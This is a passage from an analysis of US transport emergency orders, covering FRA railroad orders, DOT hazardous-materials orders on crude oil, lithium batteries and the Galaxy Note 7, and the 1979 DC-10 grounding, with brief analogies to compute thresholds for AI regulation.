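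FRA considered binding only the railroads with recent accidents. Four major railroads and four smaller ones had been in such accidents in 2005, and five other small ones since 2000. Those thirteen were about 2 percent of the 685 that the order eventually covered. FRA said it included the rest because the accidents were widely spread, track and working practices were similar across the country, and many railroads had a lot of inexperienced staff. Trains carrying hazardous materials had been involved in 11 of the 27 accidents over six years, so the next mistake could cause another disaster like the one at Graniteville. FRA concluded that limiting the order to a few railroads would be "an unjustifiable risk to public safety".

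This is a good argument because resetting a switch by hand is much the same job on any unsignalled line, so one crew's lapse is evidence about what other crews might do. FRA also exempted railroads that had already dealt with the problem. The exemption was automatic if a railroad's rules required trains to approach these switches prepared to stop, or if certain kinds of indicators protected the switches. Other railroads could petition to use an alternative that was at least as safe. FRA later widened the relief by amending the order after informal comments from railroads and unions.

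Trains could keep running under Order No. 24. Employees had to record on a form each switch they moved, tell the engineer by radio which way it was set, and, before giving up the track, confirm to the dispatcher that they had put it back. FRA estimated that the paperwork and training would take 106,250 hours a year, including 100,000 hours to give each employee an hour of instruction.

### Phones and parked trains

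FRA's next industry-wide order also began as advice. By the agency's later account, one of its working groups was refining a draft advisory on phone use by train crews in May 2008. On 12 September, a Union Pacific freight train and a Metrolink commuter train collided in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. In a notice, the Federal Railroad Administration (2008) linked its response to this crash and to other recent accidents involving phones and electronic devices.

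Administrator Joseph Boardman said in *Boardman On Restricting Improper Use of Electronic Devices by Railroad Workers* (2008) that FRA would not deal with Metrolink alone because distraction was "too catastrophic to be addressed at the operator or state level alone". FRA published Order No. 26, the *Emergency Order To Restrict On-Duty Railroad Operating Employees' Use of Cellular Telephones* (2008), on 7 October. According to the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, the order covered phones and other distracting devices, such as portable DVD players, but did not restrict the railroad radio. As with switches, FRA could fairly safely generalize from one railroad to the others, since a phone can distract an engineer on any line.

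Order No. 28, issued in August 2013, relied on a less direct inference because the accident that prompted it happened in Canada. On the night of 5 July, the operator of a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic train carrying 72 tank cars of crude oil parked it on a slope near Nantes, Quebec, and left. The lead locomotive soon caught fire. Firefighters and a railroad employee came to the site and left after the fire was out and the engine was off. About an hour later, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 63 of the tank cars derailed and oil exploded. When FRA issued its order, the estimated toll was 42 dead and five missing.

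The railroad was an American company with track in Maine and Vermont, so FRA could have limited its order to that company, but it bound every railroad on the national network. *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Attendance and Securement* (2013), published in the Federal Register, gives the evidence for the broader order. Although FRA inspectors could check only a small share of parked trains and cars, they had recorded nearly 4,950 failures to secure them properly since January 2010. Crude oil shipments had also grown from about 65,600 carloads in 2011 to about 257,450 in 2012.

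FRA applied its strictest requirements according to the amount of dangerous cargo. They covered any train or group of cars carrying either of the following:

- at least five tank cars of materials that are poisonous to inhale, a category that includes chlorine and anhydrous ammonia;
- 20 carloads or portable tanks, in any combination, of those same materials, flammable gases, flammable or combustible liquids, the most dangerous classes of explosives, or certain other hazardous substances.

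A railroad could not leave such a train unattended on a main line or main-line siding outside a yard or terminal until it had a written plan identifying where and when doing so was safe. FRA did not intend to approve the plans in advance, but it could require a railroad to keep someone with its trains if the plan did not justify leaving them unattended. Crews also had to lock the cab or remove the lever that sets the locomotive's direction, and report the number of hand brakes to a dispatcher, who recorded the details. The train at Lac-Mégantic had 72 tank cars, more than three times the 20-car threshold.

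These parts of No. 28 worked as a shared-feature order. Whether they applied depended on the quantity of cargo, not on the railroad's safety record. They are the closest railroad equivalent to a compute threshold for AI developers. Other parts required every railroad, regardless of cargo, to check its procedures for setting hand brakes, brief crews before they parked equipment, and have a qualified employee inspect any equipment that emergency responders had been on, under or between. The inspection requirement came directly from what had happened at Nantes.

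FRA's case for an emergency was weaker than in 2005. The agency acknowledged that moving hazardous cargo by rail was extremely safe. In 2011, only 20 accidents released such cargo, out of about 2.2 million shipments. It described four serious ethanol derailments since 2009 but conceded that none had involved a runaway train. It found that "gaps in the regulatory scheme" had created the emergency, which is a reason agencies ordinarily give for writing a new rule. FRA's best evidence was the thousands of violations in the inspection record, which made it plausible that an American railroad would one day make the same mistake with an oil train. Under the pipeline law, the agency might have struggled to show that such a disaster was substantially likely before an ordinary proceeding could finish.

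The order was also more burdensome than the one on switches. In a supporting document for *FRA Emergency Order No. 28* (2013), the agency estimated the paperwork at 1,981,133 hours. FRA left some contested matters out of the order and put them in a joint advisory with PHMSA on the same day. The advisory recommended that railroads review the size of their train crews and that shippers test crude oil to classify it correctly. The Transportation Department addressed the classification problem with emergency orders in 2014.

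### From emergency order to ordinary rule

FRA turned most of what these three orders required into ordinary rules, each time after roughly two years. It published the switch rule in February 2008, 28 months after Order No. 24, and the phone rule, *Restrictions on Railroad Operating Employees' Use of Cellular Telephones* (2010), just under two years after Order No. 26. It added most of Order No. 28 to its brake regulations in August 2015, two years after issuing the order. The emergency orders could last longer than these intervals because a new rule does not take effect at once. Order No. 26 stayed in force until late March 2011, as the rail union SMART explained in *FRA to make cell phone ban permanent*, so crews worked under it for almost two and a half years.

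A permanent rule can improve on an emergency order because the agency takes comments on it. Two rail unions wrote to FRA after Order No. 26, asking it to let crews use phones in a few narrow circumstances. The agency's proposed rule would allow this, according to SMART's *FRA proposes permanent cell phone ban*. An order that the agency drafts in a few weeks is likely to have flaws of this kind, and they affect many more people when the order covers a whole industry.

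Two years is a long time for an emergency, but section 20104 has no counterpart to the pipeline law's limits on using an order in place of a rule. FRA's three industry-wide orders also gave railroads time to prepare. Order No. 24 gave them about five weeks to comply fully, No. 26 took effect 20 days after publication, and No. 28 set a deadline of 1 September, 30 days after FRA issued it. By using the emergency power, FRA avoided months or years of proposal and comment, but little of the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. By contrast, the Blackwell shutdown took effect just after midnight on the day after FRA issued it.

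A railroad could use these facts in court to argue that an industry-wide order was really a rule that had skipped notice and comment. FRA could reasonably answer that Congress allowed it to act immediately, exempted emergency orders from the usual hearing requirement and provided a separate form of review for them. Courts may treat such a special procedure as replacing the general one. The railroad's stronger argument would probably be that no emergency existed, or that any emergency had ended while FRA was writing the rule.

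The industry does challenge FRA's ordinary rules in court. Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule* reports that a divided federal appeals court upheld the agency's two-person crew requirement in 2026. The court found that FRA had reasonably justified the rule on safety grounds and rejected the industry's claims of overreach. Because the case concerned an ordinary rule, it did not address how much proof FRA needs of an "emergency situation" affecting hundreds of railroads.

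### Ordering one railroad and advising the others

After two derailments caused by speed, FRA imposed binding requirements on the railroad that had crashed and left the others to voluntary measures.

On 1 December 2013, a commuter train on the Metro-North railroad entered a sharp curve in the Bronx, New York, at about 82 mph, where the limit was 30 mph. Four people died and more than 60 were injured. Metro-North had an automatic system that could slow a train if the engineer ignored a signal, but nobody had programmed it to enforce the lower speed limit at the curve. Three other accidents had happened on Metro-North's tracks that year, including a derailment and collision in Connecticut that sent more than 50 people to hospital.

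FRA issued Emergency Order No. 29 five days after the crash. Metro-North had until 10 December to list every place on its main tracks where the speed limit for passenger trains fell by more than 20 mph. At those places, it had to put a second qualified person in or next to the cab until it had modified its signal system to enforce the limits. FRA noted that other railroads had already programmed their systems to do this. That was a reason to treat the problem as Metro-North's own, but FRA did not find that every railroad had programmed its system to enforce the limit at every dangerous curve. It sent the rest of the industry a safety advisory about checking that crews obeyed speed limits.

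Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had the same weakness at Frankford Junction in Philadelphia. On 12 May 2015, a northbound train took a curve there at about 106 mph, where the limit was 50. Eight people died. Amtrak's system enforced the limit only for southbound trains. In *FRA Emergency Order No. 31, Notice No. 1* (2015), FRA compared the accident with the one on Metro-North and required similar measures from Amtrak on the Northeast Corridor, its main line between Washington and Boston.

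The speed limit dropped from 80 mph on the approach to Frankford Junction to 50 mph at the curve. If FRA had required every passenger railroad to make the list it demanded from Metro-North, Amtrak's list would have included this curve 17 months before the crash. Amtrak might not have fixed the northbound side in time, but it had already programmed the system to protect southbound trains. Making a list also takes little work, and FRA gave Metro-North only four days to do it. The case for ordering every railroad to make expensive changes to its signals was much weaker, since some had already made them. FRA could have ordered all passenger railroads to look for the problem and only those that found it to make changes.

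Order No. 31 reached somewhat beyond Amtrak. Other railroads ran passenger trains through some of the same curves, and Amtrak's changes also had to slow any of those trains that had the same speed limits. If Amtrak used a different safety procedure at a curve, the other railroads' passenger trains had to follow it too. FRA therefore allowed any affected passenger railroad to petition for relief. An order that names one company can bind others that depend on its equipment.

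In June 2015, FRA issued another advisory, recommending that passenger railroads in the rest of the country look for similar drops in the speed limit. That December, Congress passed a transport law requiring every intercity and commuter passenger railroad to survey its system for drops of more than 20 mph at curves, bridges and tunnels, and to submit a plan for dealing with them. The requirement first imposed on Metro-North thus reached the whole industry two years later, after a second fatal crash.

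### When FRA lets trains keep running

The two shutdowns suggest that FRA stops trains when it targets one railroad and changes practices when it targets all of them. Halting every railroad because crews misused phones would have been absurd. But FRA also let Metro-North and Amtrak keep running when it targeted them individually, and a more recent order shows how far it will go to avoid stopping a large passenger service.

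Silverliner IV rail cars run by SEPTA, the public transport authority for the Philadelphia area, caught fire or overheated five times in 2025. General Electric had supplied the cars in the mid-1970s. One fire, in February, forced about 325 passengers to climb down beside the tracks. The fourth incident involved a car that had already overheated in June, and apparently happened because SEPTA installed the wrong replacement part after that. Before the fifth, several crews saw a warning light and failed to report it, and mechanics left the fault unrepaired overnight.

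The NTSB recommended that SEPTA take its whole Silverliner IV fleet out of service, as Trains reported in *FRA issues an emergency order for SEPTA Silverliner IV equipment* (2025), but FRA did not require this. FRA's *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Ensuring the Safe Operation* (2025), No. 34, took effect on 2 October. It gave SEPTA 30 days to inspect all of its approximately 225 cars, withdrawing them in groups, and to fit circuits that would cut the power if a car overheated. SEPTA could end the order by meeting 14 conditions or by removing the cars from service.

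FRA said of both SEPTA and Blackwell Northern that it could not rely only on the railroad's assurances, but it made only Blackwell Northern stop. The likely disruption to the public probably explains the difference, although FRA did not give this as its reason. SEPTA runs 13 commuter lines, and the Silverliner IVs were about two-thirds of its regional fleet, according to SEPTA's *Responding to the Federal Railroad Administration Emergency Order*. SEPTA could also inspect the cars a few at a time. Blackwell Northern had no track inspection records and no qualified engineers, so it could not fix its problems while running trains.

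The softer order still caused delays, cancellations and crowded trains. SEPTA asked for more time on two conditions, and FRA responded in *Emergency Order to Prevent Fire Hazards on Passenger Equipment Operated by SEPTA* (Federal Register, 2025). The agency extended the inspection deadline to 14 November, as SEPTA had requested, but allowed only until 5 December for the heat-detection circuits, ten days less than SEPTA wanted. FRA also added three conditions, including safety reviews with every crew and mechanic and weekly updates based on the inspection results. SEPTA finished the inspections but missed the December deadline because it needed more heat-sensing wire. It restored its regular timetable on 12 January 2026.

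Order No. 34 appears to be FRA's latest emergency order. In 2026, the agency again responded to an industry-wide problem with advice. Its *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven recent accidents in which trains failed to operate at restricted speed, and recommends steps railroads can take to make their crews comply. In 2005, FRA replaced its advice on switches with an order only after another series of accidents.

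## Crude oil by rail and the Galaxy Note 7

Dangerous cargo also travels by road, water and air, and the people responsible for it include shippers and passengers as well as transport companies. Since 2005, the US Department of Transportation has had a separate emergency power over hazardous materials, which it can apply to all of them. It applied this power in 2014 to everyone who shipped or carried crude oil in rail tank cars, and in 2016 to anyone who tried to take a Galaxy Note 7 phone onto a plane.

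### From court orders to the department's own orders

Before 2005, the Transportation Department had to ask the Justice Department to sue for a restraining order or preliminary injunction to stop a dangerous shipment, and a court could rarely act before the shipment arrived, according to PHMSA's *Enhanced Enforcement Authority Procedures* (2011). A hazardous-materials law signed on 10 August 2005 let the department stop shipments without a court order, though it can still go to court.

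Section 5121(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Transportation to issue an emergency order that restricts or prohibits an activity, requires a recall, or holds a vehicle or package in place until set conditions are met. The Secretary must first determine, from an inspection, investigation, testing or research, that an unsafe condition or practice, or a violation of the hazardous-materials rules, is causing an imminent hazard. The Secretary does not have to hold a hearing first, but the order may go no further than the hazard requires.

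Congress later used much of this wording in the pipeline law and added safeguards there, such as a duty to consider an order's economic effects. Section 5121(d) and the railroad statute lack these safeguards. Section 5102 of title 49 of the U.S. Code defines an imminent hazard as a condition "relating to hazardous material", so the danger can lie in the cargo itself, whoever is handling it.

Anyone who wants a review has 20 days to petition, and the department then faces the same 30-day deadline as in a pipeline case. *Petitions for review of emergency orders* (2022), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a petitioner who wants a formal hearing to identify the facts in dispute. As with pipelines, this is harder for a company that has to comply because of other companies' accidents.

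Congress asked for final regulations within a year. PHMSA published them in March 2011, about four and a half years late, and they took effect on 2 May. The regulations let the heads of PHMSA, FRA, the FAA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, issue emergency orders. Individual inspectors got smaller powers, such as holding a suspicious package for up to 48 hours after recording their reasons. PHMSA considered emergency orders the "most transformative" change, although much of the attention went to inspectors' authority to open packages.

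### Crude oil in the wrong packing group

A company must classify a flammable liquid before shipping it. Federal rules use three packing groups, from I for the most dangerous liquids to III for the least. For crude oil, the group depends on the boiling point and the flash point, which is the lowest temperature at which the vapour can catch fire. The group affects which tank cars a shipper may use and what emergency crews learn about the cargo.

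After the Lac-Mégantic disaster in July 2013, PHMSA and FRA twice advised shippers to classify their oil properly. On 25 February 2014, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx turned this advice into an emergency order, docket DOT-OST-2014-0025, and on 6 March he replaced it with a clearer version. The Department of Transportation's *Amended and Restated Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2014) applied to everyone who offered crude oil for transport, or transported it, in rail tank cars to, from or within the United States. The department later described the February order as covering oil from the Bakken, the shale formation behind North Dakota's oil boom, but the March text covered crude oil from anywhere.

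Shippers had to test and classify their oil before handing it over. They had to ship all crude oil under the stricter requirements for group I or II, even if tests put it in group III. They could not reclassify the oil to get around the order.

The refiners' trade group AFPM complained that the February order left unclear how often shippers had to test, as Oil & Gas Journal's *DOT emergency order covers Bakken crude transportation by rail* (2014) reported. The March version still set no testing frequency. Shippers had to test often enough for the results to remain representative, taking into account when, where and at what temperature the oil came out of the ground. They could rely on older results if they knew with reasonable certainty that these still described the oil. A flexible standard was sensible for a cargo that varies from well to well, but a shipper might learn only in an enforcement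 case that it had tested too little. The civil penalty was up to $175,000 per violation or per day.

The department had evidence that some shippers were misclassifying their oil. PHMSA had taken samples during unannounced inspections and found some assigned to a less dangerous group than they belonged in. FRA's audits showed that shippers often relied on unchecked safety data sheets from the customer that contained old test results. One shipper had classified group I oil as group III and sent it in tank cars that lacked the required design improvements. Canadian authorities had also tested oil from nine undamaged cars of the Lac-Mégantic train and found that it belonged in group II, not III.

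The department did not report how many samples it had tested or what share had failed. It described two American accidents, at Aliceville, Alabama, and Casselton, North Dakota, without claiming that anyone had misclassified the oil on those trains. At Casselton, the oil train hit a car that had derailed from a grain train, and better testing of the oil would not have prevented the collision. Classification matters more after a derailment, because it affects whether the tank cars are strong enough and whether firefighters know what is burning. Those effects were still a good reason to make every shipper test, since a company using an old data sheet might not know that its oil was in the wrong group, and the department could not simply pick out the careless shippers.

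The rule against group III treatment is harder to justify, since it also applied to shippers whose tests were accurate. In Canada, by contrast, a company could avoid the extra burden by testing. The transport ministry told companies that had not tested their crude oil since 7 July 2013 to do so immediately, and to ship it by rail under group I until they had. The American rule was probably easier to enforce, because an inspector who found crude oil in a group III tank car did not have to examine the shipper's tests.

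### Why the line was one million gallons

Foxx issued another order on 7 May 2014, docket DOT-OST-2014-0067, this time only to railroads. A week earlier, a train with 105 tank cars of crude oil had derailed in Lynchburg, Virginia. One car broke open, the oil caught fire, and emergency crews evacuated about 350 people. State and local crews are usually first to reach such an accident, but they often had no way of knowing how many large oil trains passed through their area.

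The Department of Transportation's *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2014) applied to every railroad that carried 1,000,000 gallons or more of Bakken crude in a single train. Within 30 days, the railroad had to tell each state's emergency response commission how many such trains it expected to run through each county per week, and on which routes. It also had to describe the oil, provide emergency information and name a contact person. A railroad that missed the deadline could not run these trains in that state until it sent the notice. It had to update the notice before the weekly number of trains rose or fell by 25 percent or more.

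The department explained why it had chosen this quantity. A typical tank car holds 30,000 gallons, so a train reaches this threshold at about 35 cars, and every oil train in the accidents the department described had more than 70. The department also relied on water-pollution rules that determine which onshore facilities must prepare a comprehensive spill response plan. It did not want to burden railroads over smaller trains that had not caused comparable accidents.

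These are reasonable grounds for the threshold, but they don't show that the danger starts at 35 cars. The accidents would have supported any threshold up to about 70. At Lynchburg, no more than 30,000 gallons went into the river, about one tank car's worth, and a much shorter train could have spilled as much. Nine months earlier, FRA's Emergency Order No. 28 had used a threshold of 20 cars for its limits on leaving trains unattended.

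An approximate threshold was good enough here because the order required so little. A railroad with 35 cars of oil that posed no great danger had to send some information to the state and could keep running. If the department had stopped every train above the threshold, it would have needed much better evidence of how the risk changes with quantity. A compute threshold that halts AI training would likewise need much better evidence of how the risk changes with compute.

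PHMSA had started work on permanent rules in September 2013, before either order. It published the final rule, *Enhanced Tank Car Standards and Operational Controls for High-Hazard Flammable Trains* (2015), a year after the order on state notices. Some emergency responders feared that the new rule would replace that order and leave them with less information. PHMSA answered that it had not intended this and promised to address the problem. The concern was understandable, because the order was to end if a later regulation superseded it, and any duty the new rule left out could then disappear.

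### One company's batteries

In September 2016, the FAA used the same power against a single company, Braille Battery of Sarasota, Florida, which made lithium-ion batteries. On 3 June, a FedEx delivery truck carrying four Braille packages had caught fire. All four had already travelled by air. FedEx believed that one of them had started the fire, but the NTSB was still investigating the cause.

The FAA's *Notice of Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2016) reports that Braille had no proof that four of its battery designs had passed the United Nations safety tests required before batteries can be shipped by air. For two models, the company produced a three-page report supposedly from the testing firm Intertek, which denied testing them or writing the report. The FAA warned Braille on 15 June not to ship untested batteries. Between 14 July and 19 August, the company still offered DHL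 20 air shipments containing about 103 batteries, at least three of them of an unproven type. Its employees were also packing batteries without the liner bags and ties that the box instructions required.

The order of 16 September, docket FAA-2016-9156, prohibited Braille from shipping batteries by air unless they complied with the rules. It also required the company to publish its complete test records online, warn other sellers not to ship its batteries by air until it had confirmed they were a tested type, and show the FAA that its staff could pack them correctly. The FAA would lift the order once Braille showed that its shipments complied.

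This was a typical single-operator order. The FAA had to show only that Braille was sending untested and badly packed lithium batteries after a warning, not that lithium batteries in general were too dangerous to fly. The company could also answer the order by producing the missing test records, if they existed.

### A phone banned from every flight

Four weeks later, on 14 October 2016, the department issued an order about another lithium-ion battery, the one in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7. This time the order named a product, and it applied to everyone who might take that product onto a plane. The order took effect at noon the next day. The Federal Register (2016) gives its docket number as FAA-2016-9288.

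Samsung and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household goods, had first recalled the phone on 15 September. By then Samsung had received 92 reports of batteries overheating in the United States, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage, according to CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016). Owners could get a refund or a new Note 7 with a different battery, but some of the replacements overheated too. Samsung stopped making and selling the phone on 11 October, unable to identify the root cause, and two days later the recall expanded to all of the roughly 1.9 million phones.

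CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) lists 96 overheating reports, including 23 since the first recall, along with 13 reports of burns and 47 of property damage. These figures are inconsistent with September's, because the counts of burns and property damage fell, and the 92 overheating reports from September plus 23 new ones would exceed 96. Samsung may have withdrawn or reclassified some early reports, but the notice does not explain the change.

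The department cited the recalls and the overheating incidents in its order, but did not say how many incidents there had been or name any flight. It reasoned that "just one fire incident" posed a high risk of death or serious injury, and that the risk was greater in the air. The FAA had used the same argument against Braille. The department therefore concluded that each carriage of a Note 7 was an imminent hazard. Taken literally, that conclusion is a stretch, because ninety-six reports among 1.9 million phones is about one in 20,000, so any particular phone was very unlikely to catch fire on any particular flight. The argument is stronger for the phones together, because many owners might fly with them and a single fire in a cabin or hold could kill everyone on board.

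The recall gave owners a way to return their phones but did not stop them from flying with the ones they still had. Existing rules banned recalled batteries as air cargo, but PHMSA's advice in September let passengers carry a recalled Note 7 on board if they kept it switched off. The October order banned the phone from pockets, hand luggage, checked bags and cargo. Airlines had to warn passengers immediately before boarding and turn away anyone who would not give up the phone. If the crew found one during a flight, they had to tell its owner to switch it off and keep it on their person. Passengers as well as airlines faced penalties of up to $179,933 per violation per day. The department did not order Samsung to take any specific action.

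In January 2017, the department stopped requiring airlines to make the boarding announcements but kept the rest of the ban. By then, Samsung had recovered more than 93 percent of the recalled phones, and mobile networks were sending an update to stop the others from charging (Federal Register, 2017). The warning applied to fewer and fewer passengers, so dropping it was a sensible way to reduce the burden on airlines without letting the remaining phones back on board.

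Banning every Note 7 was reasonable because nobody could tell which ones were safe. Samsung had issued replacements with a different battery, but those had overheated too. Braille could ship its batteries by air again if it proved that they had passed the required tests, but Note 7 owners had no comparable way to show that a phone was safe. If Samsung had traced the fault to one batch, the department would have had to explain why it was banning the others.

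## The DC-10 grounding of 1979 and the court cases it produced

In June 1979, the FAA grounded every DC-10 registered in the United States by suspending one certificate, held by the plane's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. A passengers' group had already sued the agency because it thought the agency was doing too little. Foreign airlines then sued because the agency had also banned their DC-10s, and won.

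### The crash of Flight 191

On 25 May 1979, American Airlines Flight 191 took off from Chicago's O'Hare airport for Los Angeles. As the nose lifted, the left engine tore away, along with the pylon that attached it to the wing. The plane climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left until its wings were past vertical, and crashed 31 seconds after leaving the ground. All 271 people on board and two people on the ground died.

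A DC-10 has three engines and can fly on two. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the departing engine and pylon also cut hydraulic lines in the front of the wing. Fluid in those lines kept the slats extended. Slats are panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. Without the fluid, the air pushed the outer left slats back in, and the left wing would stall at 159 knots. The crew could not see the wing from the cockpit, and the stall warning had lost its power supply. They followed the standard procedure for a failed engine, which slowed the plane from 172 knots to 159, and the roll began.

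In a simulator, pilots who copied the crew's control movements also lost control of the aircraft. Some recovered by lowering the nose and gaining speed, but they knew what had happened to Flight 191. The NTSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to do the same.

### From inspections to a partial grounding

The FAA first tried to solve the problem with inspections. On 28 May, it issued an emergency airworthiness directive (a binding rule for an unsafe condition in an aircraft type or part) requiring US operators to inspect the pylon attachments. According to Judge Robb's (1981) appeals court opinion in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*, the inspections revealed cracks and other defects, so on 29 May the FAA ordered more thorough checks and grounded US DC-10s until airlines had done them.

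By 2 June, the NTSB had connected the cracks with a maintenance shortcut. McDonnell Douglas recommended taking the engine off the pylon before taking the pylon off the wing, but some airlines were using a forklift to remove both as one unit. A misalignment of a fraction of an inch during reinstallation could crack the pylon. The NTSB telephoned the FAA that day to urge further inspections, because American Airlines had found damage on two more aircraft. It confirmed the advice in writing two days later (the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979)).

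On 4 June, the FAA required new inspections of certain DC-10s whose engines and pylons had been removed for maintenance. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that Langhorne Bond, the FAA's Administrator, grounded only the planes that airlines had handled with a forklift. This was a shared-feature order based on an aircraft's maintenance history.

### The passengers' suit

The Airline Passengers Association, a Texas company that sold flight insurance and memberships to travellers, sued twice in federal court in Washington. It asked for an order forcing the FAA to keep every DC-10 out of the air while the plane's problems remained unsolved. One judge left that decision to the agency. In *Airline Passengers Association v. Bond*, Judge Aubrey Robinson granted the order, reasoning that passengers could otherwise suffer "irreparable damage", while "all the airlines lose is money".

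The FAA asked Robinson to wait until it could show that it had acted prudently, and he postponed the order until a hearing the next day. The agency itself then grounded the fleet, so his order never stopped a flight.

Robinson's comparison of lives with money does not settle when to issue an emergency order, because lives outweigh airline revenue in every aviation case, even when the danger is remote. The harder question was how likely another DC-10 was to lose an engine. The FAA knew more about that than a judge did, although it had changed its own answer within hours.

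### One certificate and 138 aircraft

On the evening of 5 June, the FAA confirmed cracks in two American Airlines DC-10s that had passed earlier inspections. Bond was in London, on his way to the Paris Air Show. His advisers told him that nobody had used a forklift on either plane, which seemed to rule out the maintenance explanation. At 2:20 a.m. on 6 June, he decided to ground the fleet. An FAA regional director handed the order to McDonnell Douglas's president in Los Angeles at 3:48 a.m.

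The order suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the federal approval of its design. Under the Federal Aviation Act, each plane also needed an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA could issue only if the plane conformed to its type certificate. Suspending the design approval therefore left every US-registered DC-10 without an effective airworthiness certificate. The FAA did not have to name an airline or examine its record.

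The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10* counts 138 grounded aircraft at eight US airlines. The grounding lasted 37 days, until 13 July. Although the order was addressed to one company, it worked as a shared-feature order. When the FAA grounded DC-10s again in 2025, it used an airworthiness directive instead.

Bond found "reason to believe" that the DC-10 might not meet the requirements for a type certificate, and that an emergency required him to act immediately. He did not find that the plane was unsafe. He cited continuing reports of cracks and a preliminary audit of the plane's certification data. The audit indicated that the pylon might not comply with the FAA's rule on metal fatigue and on keeping a structure safe after one part fails.

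An airline would have found this hard to answer, because the manufacturer and the FAA held most of the evidence about the design. The airline could probably still have gone to court, because the Act let anyone with a "substantial interest" in an FAA order petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

McDonnell Douglas called the decision "extreme and unwarranted". It objected that the order also grounded the series 30 and 40, although the cracks had appeared only on the series 10, the shorter-range version. That argument was weak because the engine and pylon assembly was almost identical on all three. The company had a stronger argument when it blamed airlines for departing from its recommended procedure. American answered that two McDonnell Douglas representatives had watched its first pylon change in 1977 and that the manufacturer had never objected. A McDonnell Douglas representative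 later testified that he had told American's staff the company would not encourage the method.

### How the forklifts damaged the pylons

The NTSB's final report, in December 1979, largely supported the maintenance explanation. American and Continental had been replacing bearings in the pylon attachments, as McDonnell Douglas had recommended. Removing the engine and pylon together saved American about 200 hours of labour per plane and cut the number of lines and cables to disconnect from 79 to 27.

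But the combined engine and pylon weighed 13,477 pounds, about seven times as much as the pylon alone. Their centre of gravity was about nine feet in front of the forward attachment points, compared with three feet for the pylon alone, so the end that had to fit into the wing was much harder to control. If that end moved up slightly, it could strike a fitting on the wing and crack. A pressure leak in the forklift's hydraulics could move the load imperceptibly, even if the driver was careful.

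American had used this procedure on the accident aircraft eight weeks before the crash. It left a crack about 10 inches long in the top edge of the pylon's rear bulkhead, and metal fatigue extended the damage to about 13 inches. The NTSB identified nine DC-10s with fractures there, including the one that crashed. Five belonged to American and four to Continental.

Continental had found and repaired two of its four before the accident, in December 1978 and February 1979. McDonnell Douglas described the first case in a bulletin to DC-10 operators, but the American employees responsible for pylon maintenance did not know about it. FAA rules, as the industry and apparently the agency read them, did not require anyone to report damage caused by maintenance. The FAA's principal inspector for American's maintenance base learned of the forklift method only on 30 May, five days after the crash. His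 office had earlier asked American to send only the cover sheets of its engineering orders, without the technical details.

The NTSB also named several weaknesses in the design:

- mechanics could easily damage the points where the pylon joined the wing;
- only trapped hydraulic fluid held the slats out, with no mechanical lock;
- the stall warning had one motor, which lost power with the left engine, and its computers did not share information about the slats on opposite wings.

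McDonnell Douglas had not analysed what would happen to these systems if an engine and pylon came off. It had put that failure in the same category as losing a wing. The NTSB rejected the comparison because a DC-10 can still fly after losing an engine, and its crew will need the remaining systems. The company had nevertheless followed the certification rules of the time, which the NTSB thought may have been inadequate.

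### Would an order to two airlines have been enough?

In hindsight, the FAA could have found every fractured bulkhead by ordering American and Continental to inspect their planes properly. The airline's name would still have been an imprecise way to identify the danger. A third airline had also removed engines and pylons as single units, apparently by a different method and without incident. The forklift procedure, which the FAA had chosen as its criterion on 4 June, was a better way to identify the danger.

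But an order about forklifts would have missed other problems. A United Airlines DC-10 had a crack in a different part of its pylon and 26 damaged fasteners, apparently for unrelated reasons. The fleetwide inspections also found loose or missing fasteners on some pylons. The slats and stall warning were a concern on any DC-10 that lost an engine and pylon in this way, whatever the cause.

The FAA knew much less on 6 June. It had just tried the narrower order, and the two newly discovered cracks seemed to show that the order had failed. Bond said they had changed his view from a "high likelihood of no risk" to "a sufficient likelihood of risk". His information was wrong, because the FAA determined after reviewing the maintenance reports that maintenance had caused these cracks too. But to single out the dangerous aircraft, the FAA needed reliable records of which planes the airlines had lifted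 with forklifts. Its own inspector had known about the practice for only a week, so grounding the whole fleet that night was reasonable.

Keeping the DC-10 grounded until 13 July is harder to justify. On 19 June, the FAA confirmed to its British counterpart that the engine and pylon assembly was its only area of concern. The FAA's review of the pylon's certification found gaps in the data on file, but the head of its aircraft engineering division said it found no deficiency in the design. But the agency was still investigating the slats and did not receive its final report on them until 9 July.

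The FAA lifted the suspension four days later, with conditions for every airline. Before a DC-10 could fly again, its stall warning had to take account of the outer slats on both wings. Airlines had to inspect the pylons repeatedly, in some places every 100 flying hours, and could no longer install an engine and pylon as one unit. The longer grounding thus led to a better stall warning, a safety improvement unrelated to the use of forklifts. The FAA might have obtained it sooner by letting each plane return once its airline had made the change.

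### The separate ban on foreign DC-10s

Suspending the type certificate did not stop planes registered abroad, so the FAA issued a second measure at 6 p.m. on 6 June. *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40* (1979) barred anyone from landing or taking off in a DC-10 in the United States. Foreign DC-10s already in the country or on their way could leave by the most direct route, without passengers or cargo.

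Because this was a rule, the FAA had to claim good cause for skipping notice and comment. It then invited comments until 3 August. Within a day, the FAA had halted the same aircraft type with both an order to one manufacturer and a rule that applied to everyone.

For the first two weeks, the rule caused little conflict because many foreign governments had provisionally suspended their own DC-10 certificates. European regulators and airlines then worked out a special inspection and maintenance programme. Representatives of 14 nations and 13 airlines discussed it in Zurich on 18 June while three FAA officials observed, and the review board there approved it. Britain restored its certificates the next day, on condition that airlines followed a detailed inspection programme, and other European countries took similar action.

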